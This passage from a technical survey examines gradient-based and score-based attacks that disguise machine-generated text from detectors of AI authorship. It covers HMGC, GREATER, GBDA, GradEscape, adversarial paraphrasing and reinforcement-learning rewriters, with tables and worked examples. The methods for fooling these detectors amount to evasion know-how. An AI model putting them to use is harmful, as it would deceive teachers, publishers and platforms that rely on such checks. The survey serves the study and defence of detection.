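Removing parts of the attack shows more clearly which ones matter. In the next table, the hidden detector is a second detector whose gradient was unavailable to HMGC, so the attack used a surrogate detector's gradient instead.

| Version of HMGC | Fall in detection, white-box | Fall in detection, hidden detector |
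|---|---|---|
| Complete | 97.29% | 46.35% |
| Without perplexity | 98.51% | 38.34% |
| Without the limit on meaning | 99.50% | 47.64% |
| Without the part-of-speech limit | 99.35% | 43.72% |

With the real gradient, the attack did slightly better without the perplexity term, though Zhou and colleagues attribute differences of one or two points to chance. Against the hidden detector, including the term raised the success rate by eight points. A plausible reason is that many detectors treat low perplexity as a sign of machine authorship, so raising it helps even where the surrogate's gradient is wrong. The term also slightly reduced the quality of the texts, since the complete attack raised their perplexity by 6.17 on average, compared with 5.66 without it.

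Zhou and colleagues' experiment shows that the whole procedure works, but they did not test the same procedure without the gradient. Much of its success could therefore come from trying many plausible words and keeping the ones that help.

### GREATER: fewer queries and fewer changes

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Iron Sharpens Iron*. Their attack, GREATER, needs only the target detector's classifications because it gets its gradients from a surrogate model. It has four steps.

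1. A small network, trained mainly to predict the size of the surrogate's gradient at each token, picks out the tokens that matter most.
2. The attack shifts the embedding of each chosen token in the direction that most changes the surrogate's output. A language model then suggests real tokens that fit the shifted embedding and its context, and the attack keeps those with the right part of speech.
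3. A greedy search replaces the tokens in order of importance and submits the text to the target after each replacement. It stops when the verdict changes to "human" or when it has tried 30% of the tokens.
4. A pruning step puts the original tokens back one at a time. If the text still passes, the original token stays. If not, the replacement returns.

The second step resembles HotFlip in reverse. HotFlip estimates how much each real token would change the loss, whereas GREATER starts with a useful shift in embedding space and then finds real tokens near the resulting point.

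Li and colleagues used 500 machine-generated texts to compare GREATER with other attacks on a detector they had fine-tuned from XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model. Their success rates count only texts the detector caught before the attack.

| Attack | Source of the gradient | Success rate | Queries per text | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GREATER | Surrogate | 96.6% | 63 | 7.3% |
| HQA | None | 88.1% | 284 | 23.6% |
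| TextFooler | None | 72.3% | 691 | 6.3% |
| BERTAttack | None | 71.5% | 412 | 5.8% |
| A2T | The detector itself | 45.5% | 293 | 7.0% |

GREATER succeeded more often than TextFooler with about a tenth of the queries. TextFooler, an attack from 2019, finds the important words by deleting each one and measuring how the detector's score changes, which takes one query per word. The texts in this collection average 623 tokens, so TextFooler probably uses most of its 691 queries to rank words before it replaces any. GREATER ranks words using the surrogate, without querying the target.

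Li and colleagues then changed one part of GREATER at a time.

| Version of GREATER | Success rate | Queries per text | Tokens changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 96.6% | 63 | 7.3% |
| Without pruning | 96.6% | 31 | 11.3% |
| Tokens chosen at random | 75.8% | 53 | 9.5% |
| Tokens masked, embeddings not shifted | 96.4% | 304 | 8.3% |
| Whole words replaced with dictionary synonyms | 80.9% | 28 | 16.7% |

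Choosing tokens by importance added 21 points to the success rate. Shifting the embeddings barely raised it but cut the number of queries to a fifth. Pruning removed about a third of the changes and doubled the number of queries, but left the success rate unchanged. Restricting replacements to dictionary synonyms lowered the success rate by 16 points, so the set of permitted replacements mattered nearly as much as the choice of tokens.

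Even with tokens chosen at random, GREATER did slightly better than TextFooler and used far fewer queries. This result shows that TextFooler is a weak baseline, but not that gradients are useless, because this version of GREATER still used them to suggest replacements.

### The white-box attack that came last

The comparison also contains evidence against the gradient's usefulness. A2T, the only one of the five attacks that used the detector's own gradient, had the lowest success rate. HQA used only the detector's verdicts and succeeded almost twice as often.

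The two attacks were built for different purposes. Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T to produce training examples quickly. Like HMGC, A2T uses the gradient's norm to decide which words to try. It then draws replacements from a fixed list of near-synonyms and discards any that change the part of speech or, as measured by a small language model, alter the text's meaning too much. Replacing TextFooler's deletion ranking with the gradient ranking cut the time to attack 1,000 film reviews from 17,268 seconds to 8,760, and the complete A2T took 5,988. Yoo and Qi describe its success rates as fairly low and attribute this to the strict limits on replacements.

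HQA, described in *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), begins by replacing nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with random synonyms until the classifier's label changes. It then restores the original words one by one, each time choosing the word that brings the text closest to the original meaning, and stops when any further restoration would bring back the old label. Last, it looks for better synonyms for the words that remain changed. Altering much of the text at the start gives the attack a good chance of changing the label, but makes it hard to undo all the unnecessary changes. On Li and colleagues' detector, HQA's final texts had 23.6% of their tokens changed, more than three times as many as A2T's. They were also less similar in meaning to the originals and much less fluent.

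But more changes cannot be the whole explanation. TextFooler and BERTAttack changed no more tokens than A2T and also had no gradient, yet they succeeded on over 70% of the texts. TextFooler takes its synonyms from the same kind of list as A2T. The remaining possible explanations are the stricter limits, the ranking itself and the details of the implementation. Li and colleagues describe A2T as trying the least important words first and the most important last, though this may be a mistake in the description rather than how they ran the attack.

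A2T's query count is also hard to compare with the others' because, as *WADBERT* (2026) points out, a backward pass gives an attacker more information than an ordinary query does. *WADBERT* tested a classifier of malicious web requests against a variant of A2T that takes its replacements from a masked model, as HMGC does, and found that the classifier had limited robustness to it. This fits the idea that the strict synonym list made A2T less effective, though the tests' checks could not guarantee that an altered request would still work as an attack.

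### What the gradient adds to a search

To isolate the gradient's effect, an experiment has to vary only the search and keep the permitted replacements the same. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) did this for classifiers of reviews and of sentence pairs, but did not test detectors. The table shows success rates against BERT on 1,000 business reviews, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets. The three columns use different sources of replacements, each with its own limits.

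| Search | Embedding neighbours | WordNet synonyms | HowNet substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Words ranked by gradient norm | 33.2% (55) | 53.7% (94) | 77.6% (189) |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Beam search | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |

The source of replacement words had by far the largest effect. Moving from embedding neighbours to HowNet, a database of word meanings, more than doubled the success rate of every method. Ranking words by the gradient instead of trying them in random order changed the success rate by at most about five percentage points, except on the sentence pairs with HowNet replacements, where the success rate was 68.4% with the gradient and 82.6% with random order. In 12 of 15 scenarios, rankings that used no gradient did as well as the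 gradient or better.

However, using the gradient took between a third and a half as many queries as deletion on these reviews. This difference hardly matters for short texts, but ranking words by deletion needs another query for each additional word, while ranking them by gradient always takes one forward and one backward pass.

These results seem to conflict with the 21 points that GREATER gained from choosing its tokens well. The stopping rule probably explains part of the difference. Yoo and colleagues let the search continue until it had tried every word, so a poor order wasted queries but did not exclude any words. GREATER stops after 30% of the tokens, so the order determines which tokens it tries at all. A good ranking matters more when the attacker must leave most of the text unchanged.

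Yoo and colleagues tested only the gradient's norm, not HotFlip's full rule, which also uses the gradient's direction to choose the replacement. *Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to testing that rule, with an attack that estimates gradients from a classifier's responses. The estimates helped slightly when loose limits left more replacements to choose from, but not when the limits were tight. In the loose setting, swapping words for their nearest neighbours, without using the classifier to choose them, worked nearly every time and took about a tenth of the queries. Berger and colleagues concluded that the usual tests were too easy and their limits too strict to tell search methods apart.

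Even with an accurate gradient, an attack can succeed less often if it searches inefficiently. The HotFlip procedure that Su and colleagues started from picks a random position in the text and tries the 150 best-ranked tokens there. If none of them helps, it may pick the same position again and retry the same tokens. Su and colleagues kept the gradient and the number of candidates but tried the five best tokens at each of 30 positions, moving to lower-ranked tokens when those failed. Against one retrieval system, this change raised the success rate by 15 points, to 81%.

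Recent evidence suggests that word swaps can also fail almost completely. In *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, Creanga and Dinu (2026) attacked a RoBERTa detector without using its gradient. They used BERT to propose substitutions and, at each step, searched for the one that lowered the detector's score most. For 49 of 50 texts, no substitution lowered the score enough to be worth making. They infer that the evidence of machine authorship is spread over the whole text rather than concentrated in a few words.

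Saturation could produce the same result. In another of Creanga and Dinu's experiments, the machine texts had an average score of 0.9999 before any changes. At that score, a swap can lower z considerably while barely changing p, so a search that requires a visible fall in p would stop at the first step. The gradient of the loss for the label "human" would still show which swaps lower z. If the evidence is spread out, many small reductions in z could add up, as small changes to many pixels do in an image, but Creanga and Dinu did not try this.

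Their detector was also far from usable. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 76.3% of formal human texts, and a detector that flags most formal writing will be hard to evade by swapping words. Raising the threshold to 0.9999 removed the false positives, but the detector then caught only 1.2% of machine texts. HMGC evaded a RoBERTa detector that had few false positives, so the type of model does not by itself protect against word swaps.

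On this evidence, the gradient mainly saves queries. An attacker can use it to find which words to change without querying the detector about each one, which matters most when the text is long, the detector limits queries, or only a small part of the text may change. Whether the attack succeeds depends more on which replacements the attacker allows and how many of them the search tries on the detector. Hiding the gradient makes these attacks slower and makes them require more queries, but HQA's 88% shows that an attacker who can submit a few hundred versions of a text and accept clumsier wording does not need it.

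## How can a rewriting model be trained through the detector?

HMGC and GREATER start a new search for every text. An attacker with many texts to disguise can instead train one model to rewrite any of them, using the detector's output as the training signal. This training requires the gradient of the detector's loss with respect to the rewriter's weights. A backward pass through the detector reaches the embeddings of its input words but normally stops there, because the step that chose those words has no useful gradient.

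### Why choosing a word blocks the gradient

At each position, a rewriting model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a decoding step then picks one. Suppose the model gives "utilise" a probability of 0.60 and "use" 0.30. If a small change in the weights moves these to 0.59 and 0.31, the most probable word is still "utilise". The detector receives the same text and the loss doesn't change, so its derivative is zero. The derivative stays zero until the two probabilities cross, where the text changes abruptly and the derivative does not exist. Sampling the word instead of taking the most probable one doesn't help, because a given draw also stays the same under most small changes in the weights.

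With a soft embedding, the attacker gives the detector an average of all the rows of the embedding table, weighted by the rewriter's probabilities, instead of choosing one token and looking up its row. A small change in the probabilities moves this average slightly, so the gradient can flow back through it.

The toy detector from the HotFlip example computes z = 4a − 2b. Suppose the passage is a single word and the vocabulary has three words.

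| Word | Embedding | z for the real word | Probability at first | Probability after some training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| utilise | (1, 0) | 4 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| employ | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| use | (−1, 0.5) | −5 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The first soft embedding is

0.6 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.3 × (−1, 0.5) = (0.35, 0.2)

This gives z = 1 and p = 0.731. The gradient of the loss for the label "human" with respect to z is p, so its gradient with respect to each word's probability is 0.731 times that word's z: 2.92 for "utilise", 0.73 for "employ" and −3.66 for "use". Moving one percentage point of probability from "utilise" to "use" therefore lowers the loss by about 0.066. Backpropagation carries these gradients back to the rewriter's weights.

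After some training, the soft embedding is (0.05, 0.26), z is −0.32 and p is 0.42, so the soft text passes at a threshold of 0.5. But "utilise" is still the most probable word. If the rewriter outputs it, z is 4 and the detector's score is 0.98. The soft text passed only because "use", which does not appear in the final text, lowered the average.

In this linear example, the soft text's z must lie between the lowest and highest z of the real words. This need not hold for a transformer. The average of several embeddings may be far from any real token's embedding, in a region the detector's training did not cover, and could score lower than every real word. An attacker must therefore test the decoded text.

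### GBDA: making the soft text closer to real words

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, narrowed this gap with a technique called the Gumbel-softmax. It builds on an exact way to draw a random word: add a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each word's probability, and pick the word with the largest total. Each word then wins as often as its probability requires. The Gumbel-softmax keeps the random numbers but replaces "pick the largest" with a smooth formula:

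weight of word j = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ) / T) / Σᵥ exp((θᵥ + gᵥ) / T)

Here θⱼ is the word's log-probability (adding the same constant to every θ changes nothing), gⱼ is its random number, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The temperature T controls how close the result is to a single word. Suppose the random numbers for "utilise", "employ" and "use" are 0.2, 0.1 and 1.5, and the words have their first probabilities from the table. At T = 1 the weights are 0.33, 0.05 and 0.61. At T = 0.1 they are 0.002, 0.000 and 0.998, so the detector's input is very close to "use". Other draws will produce something close to "utilise", and training has to lower the loss on average over the draws. T can't be too low, because as it approaches zero, the weights stop responding to small changes in θ and the original problem returns.

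Guo and colleagues' attack, GBDA, optimises a table of θ values for a single text rather than training a rewriter. The table has a row for each position and a column for each token in the vocabulary, so a 300-token passage with BERT's vocabulary needs about 9.2 million values. These values initially favour the original tokens strongly. GBDA then uses 100 steps of gradient descent to reduce a weighted sum of the classifier's loss, the text's improbability under a language model, and its distance in meaning from the original. All three can be computed from soft embeddings.

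GBDA then draws up to 100 real texts from the table, stopping at the first one that the classifier gets wrong. It draws repeatedly because a low soft loss doesn't guarantee that any particular draw will succeed.

Guo and colleagues tested GBDA on classifiers of topic, sentiment and logical relations between sentences, but not on detectors. GBDA cut BERT's accuracy on news topics from 95.1% to 2.5% and took about 20 seconds per text. Without the language-model term, the altered texts contained fragments such as "Thecom Commission". With the term, one altered article read smoothly but reported that the European Union was about to open accession talks with Barcelona instead of Turkey. GBDA can replace tokens but cannot insert or delete them, which also limits how natural its texts can be.

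### Earlier attempts to train an attacker

Researchers were training models to attack text classifiers before GBDA. *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2018) presented a learned attack as a scalable alternative to searching each text separately. *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) came closer to the later attacks on detectors. It took a model trained to reproduce its input, connected the model's output to a frozen classifier of short reviews through the Gumbel-softmax, and trained the model on a weighted sum of three losses, for the classifier's prediction, the wording and the meaning. The trained model no longer needed the classifier and produced altered reviews about ten times faster than existing attacks.

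One version of Xu and colleagues' rewriter reduced the classifier's accuracy to 28.4% on negative reviews but left it at 99.8% on positive ones, and they had to change the loss to correct this imbalance. It would not matter against a detector, because an attacker usually only wants machine text to be classified as human.

Training a generator against a classifier can also fail completely. *Stochastic Parrots Looking for Stochastic Parrots* (Da Silva Gameiro, Kucharavy and Guerraoui, 2023) put GPT-2 into an existing system in which a generator and a classifier train against each other. After two rounds, GPT-2 wrote only the word "a". The classifier's reward for an opening "a" was about 870, while no later word in the published samples earned more than 11. The system also did not require the output to stay close to a given text. The researchers then switched to a fixed classifier, first of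 sentiment and later of machine authorship, and fine-tuned GPT-2 on its output.

### GradEscape step by step

GradEscape, the 2025 attack by Meng and colleagues, trains a rewriter through a detector of machine-generated text. One training step works as follows.

1. The rewriter reads a machine-written text and outputs a probability for every token at each position. In most of the experiments it is BART, a model with 139 million parameters that turns one text into another.
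2. Multiplying these probabilities by the detector's embedding table gives one soft embedding per position.
3. The detector, whose weights stay fixed, scores the soft text, and the attacker computes the loss for the label "human".
4. Two more losses compare the soft text with the original in wording and in meaning.
5. A backward pass gives the gradient of the weighted sum with respect to the rewriter's weights, and the rewriter takes a small step against it.

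GradEscape uses the rewriter's probabilities directly, without Gumbel noise. It needs only machine-written texts, not human texts or examples of good rewrites. Meng and colleagues used 9,000 machine-written texts from each collection. Beam search produces the final text by looking for a probable sequence of real tokens.

Each loss prevents a different failure. With only the detector's loss, the rewriter could turn every input into the same passage, as long as the detector passed it. The wording loss prevents this. It is the average of −ln(probability of the original token) over all positions, so a position's loss is 0.11 if the original token's probability is 0.9, and 2.3 if it is 0.1. With only the wording loss, the rewriter would learn to copy its input, and the detector would flag the copy.

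The wording loss doesn't distinguish between harmless and harmful replacements. If the original token keeps the same probability, the wording loss is the same for changing "yes" to "no" as for changing "large" to "big". The meaning loss is meant to penalize the harmful replacements more. It grows with the squared distance between a sentence encoder's vectors for the original and the soft text. The wording loss probably also narrows the gap between soft and real text, because it concentrates the probability at most positions on one token.

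### The obstacle of different tokenizers

The multiplication in step 2 works only if the rewriter and the detector have the same tokens in the same order in their vocabularies, as BART and RoBERTa do. BART and GPT-2 split text in the same way but number the tokens differently. For example, "different" in the middle of a sentence is token 430 for BART and 1180 for GPT-2. Meng and colleagues solved this by rearranging the columns of the probability table.

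BERT and BART split words differently. BART divides "tokenizers" into "token" and "izers", while BERT divides it into "token", "izer" and "s". BART's probability for "izers" has no matching row in BERT's table, so rearranging columns isn't enough. Meng and colleagues knew of no ready-made model that rewrites text with BERT's kind of tokenizer, so they built one. They copied BERT's weights into both the half that reads text and the half that writes it, and set the remaining weights at random. They trained the model for 5,000 steps to repeat ordinary text, and only then trained it against the detector. The attack also achieved high evasion rates against BERT detectors, so a different tokenizer requires extra training from the attacker but offers little protection.

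### White-box results

Meng and colleagues tested GradEscape on four collections of machine-written text: news articles by GROVER, a 2019 model; answers by ChatGPT (HC3); research abstracts by GPT-3.5 (GPA); and introductions to Wikipedia articles by GPT-3 (GPTWiki). For each collection, they used 6,000 human and 6,000 machine texts to train detectors built on RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BERT. Before the attack, each detector missed less than 2% of the machine texts.

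The RoBERTa detectors' false-positive rates were 0.6% on HC3, 1.2% on GPA, 3.4% on GPTWiki and 14.8% on the news articles. The news detector flagged about one in seven human-written articles, which would be too many for most uses. At a threshold with few false positives, it would have missed more machine-written articles even without an attack.

An attack that changes more of the text tends to evade detection more often, so Meng and colleagues compared attacks at similar ROUGE values. ROUGE measures how much wording two texts share, and a value of 1 means complete overlap. The next table gives evasion rates at a ROUGE of about 0.9 against two more elaborate detectors. MPU uses a training method designed for short texts, and CheckGPT adds a second network on top of a frozen language model.

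| Texts and detector | GradEscape | DIPPER | SentPara | DFTFooler | Random synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROVER, MPU | 96.6% | 96.3% | 24.8% | 96.4% | 78.9% |
| HC3, MPU | 76.6% | 0.5% | 5.4% | 23.0% | 17.1% |
| GPA, MPU | 40.4% | 0.5% | 1.2% | 17.3% | 16.1% |
| GPTWiki, MPU | 61.6% | 0.8% | 27.9% | 59.9% | 46.7% |
| GROVER, CheckGPT | 97.2% | 90.1% | 1.8% | 10.4% | 6.1% |
| HC3, CheckGPT | 70.4% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 54.5% | 56.2% |
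| GPA, CheckGPT | 85.8% | 2.4% | 9.3% | 46.8% | 50.3% |
| GPTWiki, CheckGPT | 53.4% | 3.7% | 41.2% | 46.9% | 52.9% |

DIPPER is a paraphraser with 11 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as GradEscape's rewriter. SentPara paraphrases one sentence at a time, and DFTFooler replaces the words to which a language model assigns the highest probability. GradEscape came first in all eight comparisons, but in three of them its lead was under two percentage points. Against CheckGPT on the Wikipedia introductions, replacing random words with synonyms worked almost as well as GradEscape.

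Fixing the overlap at 0.9 puts a paraphraser like DIPPER at a disadvantage, since its purpose is to change the wording, though many attackers don't mind how much of the wording changes. The fixed overlap explains only part of DIPPER's poor results. Even at settings that allowed more rewriting, it evaded the plain RoBERTa, GPT-2 and BERT detectors less than 40% of the time on every collection except the news articles.

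None of the four rival attacks uses information from the detector, so this comparison, like HMGC's with DIPPER, does not isolate the effect of the gradient. Meng and colleagues left out TextFooler because it needs many queries, and they did not test HMGC.

### Easy and hard collections

The news articles were the easiest to disguise from the plain detectors too. GradEscape changed only a few words in them, but it reorganised whole sentences in ChatGPT's answers. A likely reason is that the detector gave the news articles less confident scores before the attack. In the sample texts that Meng and colleagues published, the original score was 0.842 for a news article and at least 0.999 for the texts from the other collections. A score of 0.842 means z = 1.7, and 0.999 means z = 6.9, so the attack had to lower z about four times as much for the other texts to reach a threshold of 0.5. These are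 single examples, but the detector's lower accuracy on news also supports this explanation.

Heavier rewriting damaged the texts more. On HC3, GradEscape's output against MPU had a perplexity of 19.5, making it more fluent than the output of DFTFooler, which swaps words (46.4), but less fluent than that of DIPPER, a large paraphraser (11.1). ChatGPT's original HC3 answers had a perplexity of about 9. Against the plain detectors, the word-swapping attacks sometimes evaded detection more often than GradEscape at the same overlap, but their texts were harder to read.

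The meaning loss did not keep facts intact. In a report on a swimming meet, GradEscape changed a relay time from 3:47.28 to "3.13.73" and added a fourth team to the results, yet the two versions still scored 0.996 out of 1 for similarity in meaning. GradEscape also changed an answer saying that cracking one's knuckles was unlikely to damage the joints into one that mentioned such damage as a possible cause of discomfort.

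Meng and colleagues also used GPT-4o to compare 300 originals from each collection with their rewrites. GPT-4o flagged major changes of meaning in 7% of the news articles, 21% of the Wikipedia introductions, 29% of ChatGPT's answers and 33% of the abstracts. The figures for DIPPER were between 11% and 14%. All these rewrites count as successes in the evasion rates, although the changed meaning might cause problems for a student or journalist who submitted one.

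### Was it the first gradient-based attack on detectors?

Zhou and colleagues published HMGC, a gradient-based attack on detectors of machine-generated text, in April 2024, and Li and colleagues published another, GREATER, in February 2025. Meng and colleagues presented GradEscape in August 2025, so their description of it as "the first gradient-based evader" for such detectors is wrong if taken literally.

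It is easier to defend the narrower claim that GradEscape was the first of the attacks on detectors described here to use the detector's gradient to update the weights of a model that writes the whole text. HMGC and GREATER use gradients only to guide a separate search for each text. Most of GradEscape's parts already existed, though. GBDA had used soft embeddings against other classifiers, and Xu and colleagues had trained a rewriter through a frozen classifier with the same three kinds of loss. Meng and colleagues point out that, unlike GBDA, their rewriter works without the target once trained, but Xu and colleagues' rewriter could do that four years earlier. Meng and colleagues cite neither that paper nor HMGC.

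GradEscape applies an existing technique to detectors, adds a method for handling different tokenizers, and shows that plain probabilities work without Gumbel noise. It also works on detectors whose gradient is hidden, by using a surrogate.

### Paying for the search once

Training GradEscape's rewriter took less than 50 minutes. It then rewrote 100 texts in 105 seconds using 2.5 GB of graphics memory, which an ordinary gaming card has. DIPPER took 412 seconds and needed 43.5 GB. In the tests for *MASH*, on different hardware, GradEscape took 1.7 seconds per text and HMGC took 86. At those speeds, GradEscape makes up for its training time after about 36 texts. If HMGC takes 9.25 seconds per text, as Zhou and colleagues measured, that rises to about 370. Either number is small for someone running a website or a spam campaign, but a student with one essay would do better to run a search on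 that essay alone.

Once trained, the rewriter needs neither the detector nor its gradient. Its owner can give copies to people who know nothing about either, and Meng and colleagues warn that attackers could distribute it this way. The detector's operator could notice an attack that searches for an evasive version of each text, because it submits many slightly different versions, but a text from a trained rewriter is submitted only once.

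In return, the attacker no longer checks each text against the detector, and the one version that the rewriter produces may not pass. The rewriter also works best on texts like those in its training data. Meng and colleagues replaced a growing share of the training texts with texts from another collection, keeping the RoBERTa detector and the test texts the same. The evasion rate stayed above half of its original value as long as some of the training texts matched the test texts, and dropped sharply when none did. Someone who receives a copy of the rewriter therefore needs to write the kind of text it was trained on. The rewriter is also trained against one version of the detector, so its owner may have to retrain it when the operator updates the detector.

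### Do detectors rely on style?

Meng and colleagues attribute GradEscape's success to differences in style between the human and machine texts in the detectors' training data. The human texts are more colloquial and sometimes contain spelling mistakes, while the machine texts are more uniform. If a detector relies on these differences, a rewriter can remove them without changing the text's meaning.

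Their evidence for this is mixed. They had a language model rephrase all the human and machine texts to give them a similar style, then trained new detectors on the results. If style had been the only clue, the new detectors should have done little better than guessing. Accuracy on the news articles fell from 91.7% to 60.9%, but on the other three collections it fell by at most 5.1 percentage points, to between 94% and 98%. Either those detectors also relied on content, or the rephrasing left traces of the original style.

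*MASH* offers more direct support. Its rewriter first learns to imitate human writing from pairs of texts, then learns from the detector's reactions to its output. After the first stage alone, it evaded a RoBERTa detector on 68% to 92% of texts in four collections. The detector helped select the pairs, so this stage was not entirely independent of it, but most of the effect came from imitating style.

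The first stage worked only 9% of the time on a fifth collection, of Reuters news. The detector trained on Reuters articles labelled most samples from two other collections as machine-generated, although the team had wanted to use them as examples of human writing. It seems to have treated only Reuters-style writing as human. Wolff and Wolff's detector had the opposite bias and labelled almost anything unfamiliar as human. How each detector classified an unfamiliar style depended on which texts were in its training data.

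Two studies from 2026 found that newer detectors are worse at catching machine-written text that lacks the style of a chatbot. In *Agents Can Use Base Models to Evade AI Detection*, Dhingra and Pruthi (2026) had an AI agent assemble its answers from the output of a base model, a language model that has not yet been trained to behave like a chatbot. Most of the resulting text lacked that style, and Pangram 4's detection rate fell from 77% to 24%. Dhingra and Pruthi urge detector companies to add such text to their training data.

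*UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff* (2026), an entry in a competition to evade detectors, suggests that adding training data may not be enough. Training a detector on the previous year's attacks cut their success rate to 2.5% or less, but texts in a historical style still evaded it 84.6% of the time, and texts in a modernist stream-of-consciousness style 65% of the time. The team expected that adding old prose to the training data would cut the success rate of the historical style to 20% or below, but the rate did not change. Imitating the human texts in the training data failed as an attack, while writing in a style far from anything the detector had been trained on succeeded, whether or not people write that way today.

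## What can an attacker do without seeing the gradient?

An attacker without a detector's parameters cannot compute its gradient, but may still see its scores or verdicts. The attacker can use these to select rewrites that the detector labels as human-written, or to train a model to write more of them. The attacker can also download another detector and use its gradient instead.

### Trying many rewrites

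The simplest attack is to rewrite a text many times and keep a version that passes the detector. Suppose each rewrite has a 2% chance of passing, independently of the others. The chance that 100 rewrites all fail is 0.98^100, or 13%, so the chance that at least one passes is 87%.

Real rewrites of a text are correlated because they share its subject, facts and usually its order of argument, and the same program writes them all. If the detector reacts to something they share, it will catch nearly every version. An average pass rate of 2% can hide large differences between texts. For example, if each rewrite passes 4% of the time for half of the texts and never for the other half, 100 rewrites will produce at least one that passes for only about 49% of the texts. If every rewrite passes for 2% of the texts and none passes for the rest, extra rewrites don't help.

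In *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab*, Tommasel and Rodriguez (2026) trained language models to evade a detector and tested them on 66 writing prompts. One model evaded the detector on 30.3% of the prompts at the first try and on 80.3% within ten tries. If the tries had been independent, the second figure would have been about 97%.

The correlation was stronger still in an experiment in *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-2 detector caught 11.1% of ordinary paraphrases at a false-positive rate of 1%. When the attacker generated four paraphrases of each text and kept the one with the lowest score, the detector still caught 5.8%. If the detector's results on the four paraphrases had been independent, it would have caught about 0.015%.

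### Letting a detector choose each word

An attacker can also use a detector's scores to choose each token as the text is written. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) does this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the paraphraser. At each step, the paraphraser proposes up to 50 likely next tokens. The attack adds each one separately to the text so far, runs a detector on the result, and keeps the token that gives the lowest score.

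The attack uses the detector's scores instead of its gradient, and rewriting 300 tokens can take up to 15,000 runs of the detector. The attacker therefore uses a published detector as a guide and hopes that the finished text will also pass the hidden one.

The next table gives detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. MAGE is a detector trained on a varied collection of texts, also called MAGE, and RADAR is a detector trained to resist paraphrasing. GLTR is a likelihood-based detector that uses how highly a language model ranks each token. KGW and Unigram are watermarks.

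| Detector | Unaltered | Ordinary paraphrase | Guided by OpenAI's detector | Guided by MAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's detector | 16.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| MAGE | 76.8% | 61.6% | 14.2% | 4.5% |
| RADAR | 12.4% | 14.0% | 4.4% | 7.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3% | 32.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| GLTR | 17.4% | 4.9% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| KGW watermark | 100% | 29.5% | 13.1% | 11.3% |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9% | 60.9% | 29.4% | 34.4% |

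In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues report that attacks guided by OpenAI's detector cut detection rates by 88% on average. This is a relative reduction, and several of the detectors caught few texts before the attack. RADAR's detection rate, for instance, fell by 64%, from 12.4% to 4.4%. The result for MAGE is more informative, because MAGE caught most of the unaltered texts but only one in seven after an attack guided by a different detector. Ordinary paraphrasing accounts for most of the damage to the KGW watermark.

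### Training on scores alone

Selection leaves the paraphraser unchanged, so the attacker has to repeat the search for every text. Reinforcement learning uses only the detector's score to change the paraphraser's weights, making it more likely to produce texts that pass the detector. GradEscape also changes the weights, but it does so by sending the detector's gradient back through soft embeddings.

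Let π(y) be the probability that a rewriter with weights θ turns a given text into y. Let the reward r(y) be 1 − p(y), which is high when the detector's score is low. The attacker wants to raise the expected reward:

J = Σ π(y) r(y)

The sum runs over every text the rewriter could produce. For any particular y, the reward is a fixed number that doesn't depend on θ, so only the probabilities change when the weights change:

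∇J = Σ r(y) ∇π(y)

The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇ln π(y). Substituting this turns the sum into an average over the rewriter's own output:

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇ln π(y) = E[r(y) ∇ln π(y)]

The attacker can estimate this average by sampling rewrites, scoring them, and multiplying each score by the gradient of that rewrite's log-probability. The attacker computes this gradient with a backward pass through their own rewriter, so they don't need the detector's gradient.

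As noted earlier, choosing a word blocks the gradient, because a small change in the rewriter's weights usually leaves a single decoded text unchanged. But the expected reward still has a gradient, because it averages over all the texts the rewriter might produce, and their probabilities change smoothly with the weights.

The example with "utilise", "employ" and "use" illustrates the identity. Their probabilities were 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3, and the toy detector's scores give them rewards of 0.018, 0.269 and 0.993, so the expected reward is 0.336. Suppose each word's probability is proportional to exp(θ), with a separate θ for each word. The gradient for a word is then its probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward, which is −0.191 for "utilise", −0.007 for "employ" and +0.197 for "use". A small step in this direction makes "use" more likely, although the attacker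 has seen only three scores from the detector.

With real texts the estimate is noisy, because it relies on a few samples from an enormous number of possible texts. Subtracting a constant from every reward can reduce the noise. It doesn't bias the result, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the average of ∇ln π(y) is therefore zero. GRPO, a popular method, samples a group of rewrites of the same text, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes rewrites with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

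If the service returns only verdicts, the reward is 1 or 0, and the rewriter learns from a group only if its members get different verdicts. If each text has a 2% chance of passing, 85% of groups of eight contain no passing text. Scores are more useful because they show which of eight failures came closest to passing.

### The penalty for drifting

A rewriter trained on the detector's score alone can drift into nonsense. Attackers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model, π₀:

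maximise E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over texts from the new model. It is zero if the two models are identical and positive otherwise. The weight β sets how strongly drift is penalized.

This problem has an exact solution. Define a new distribution

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

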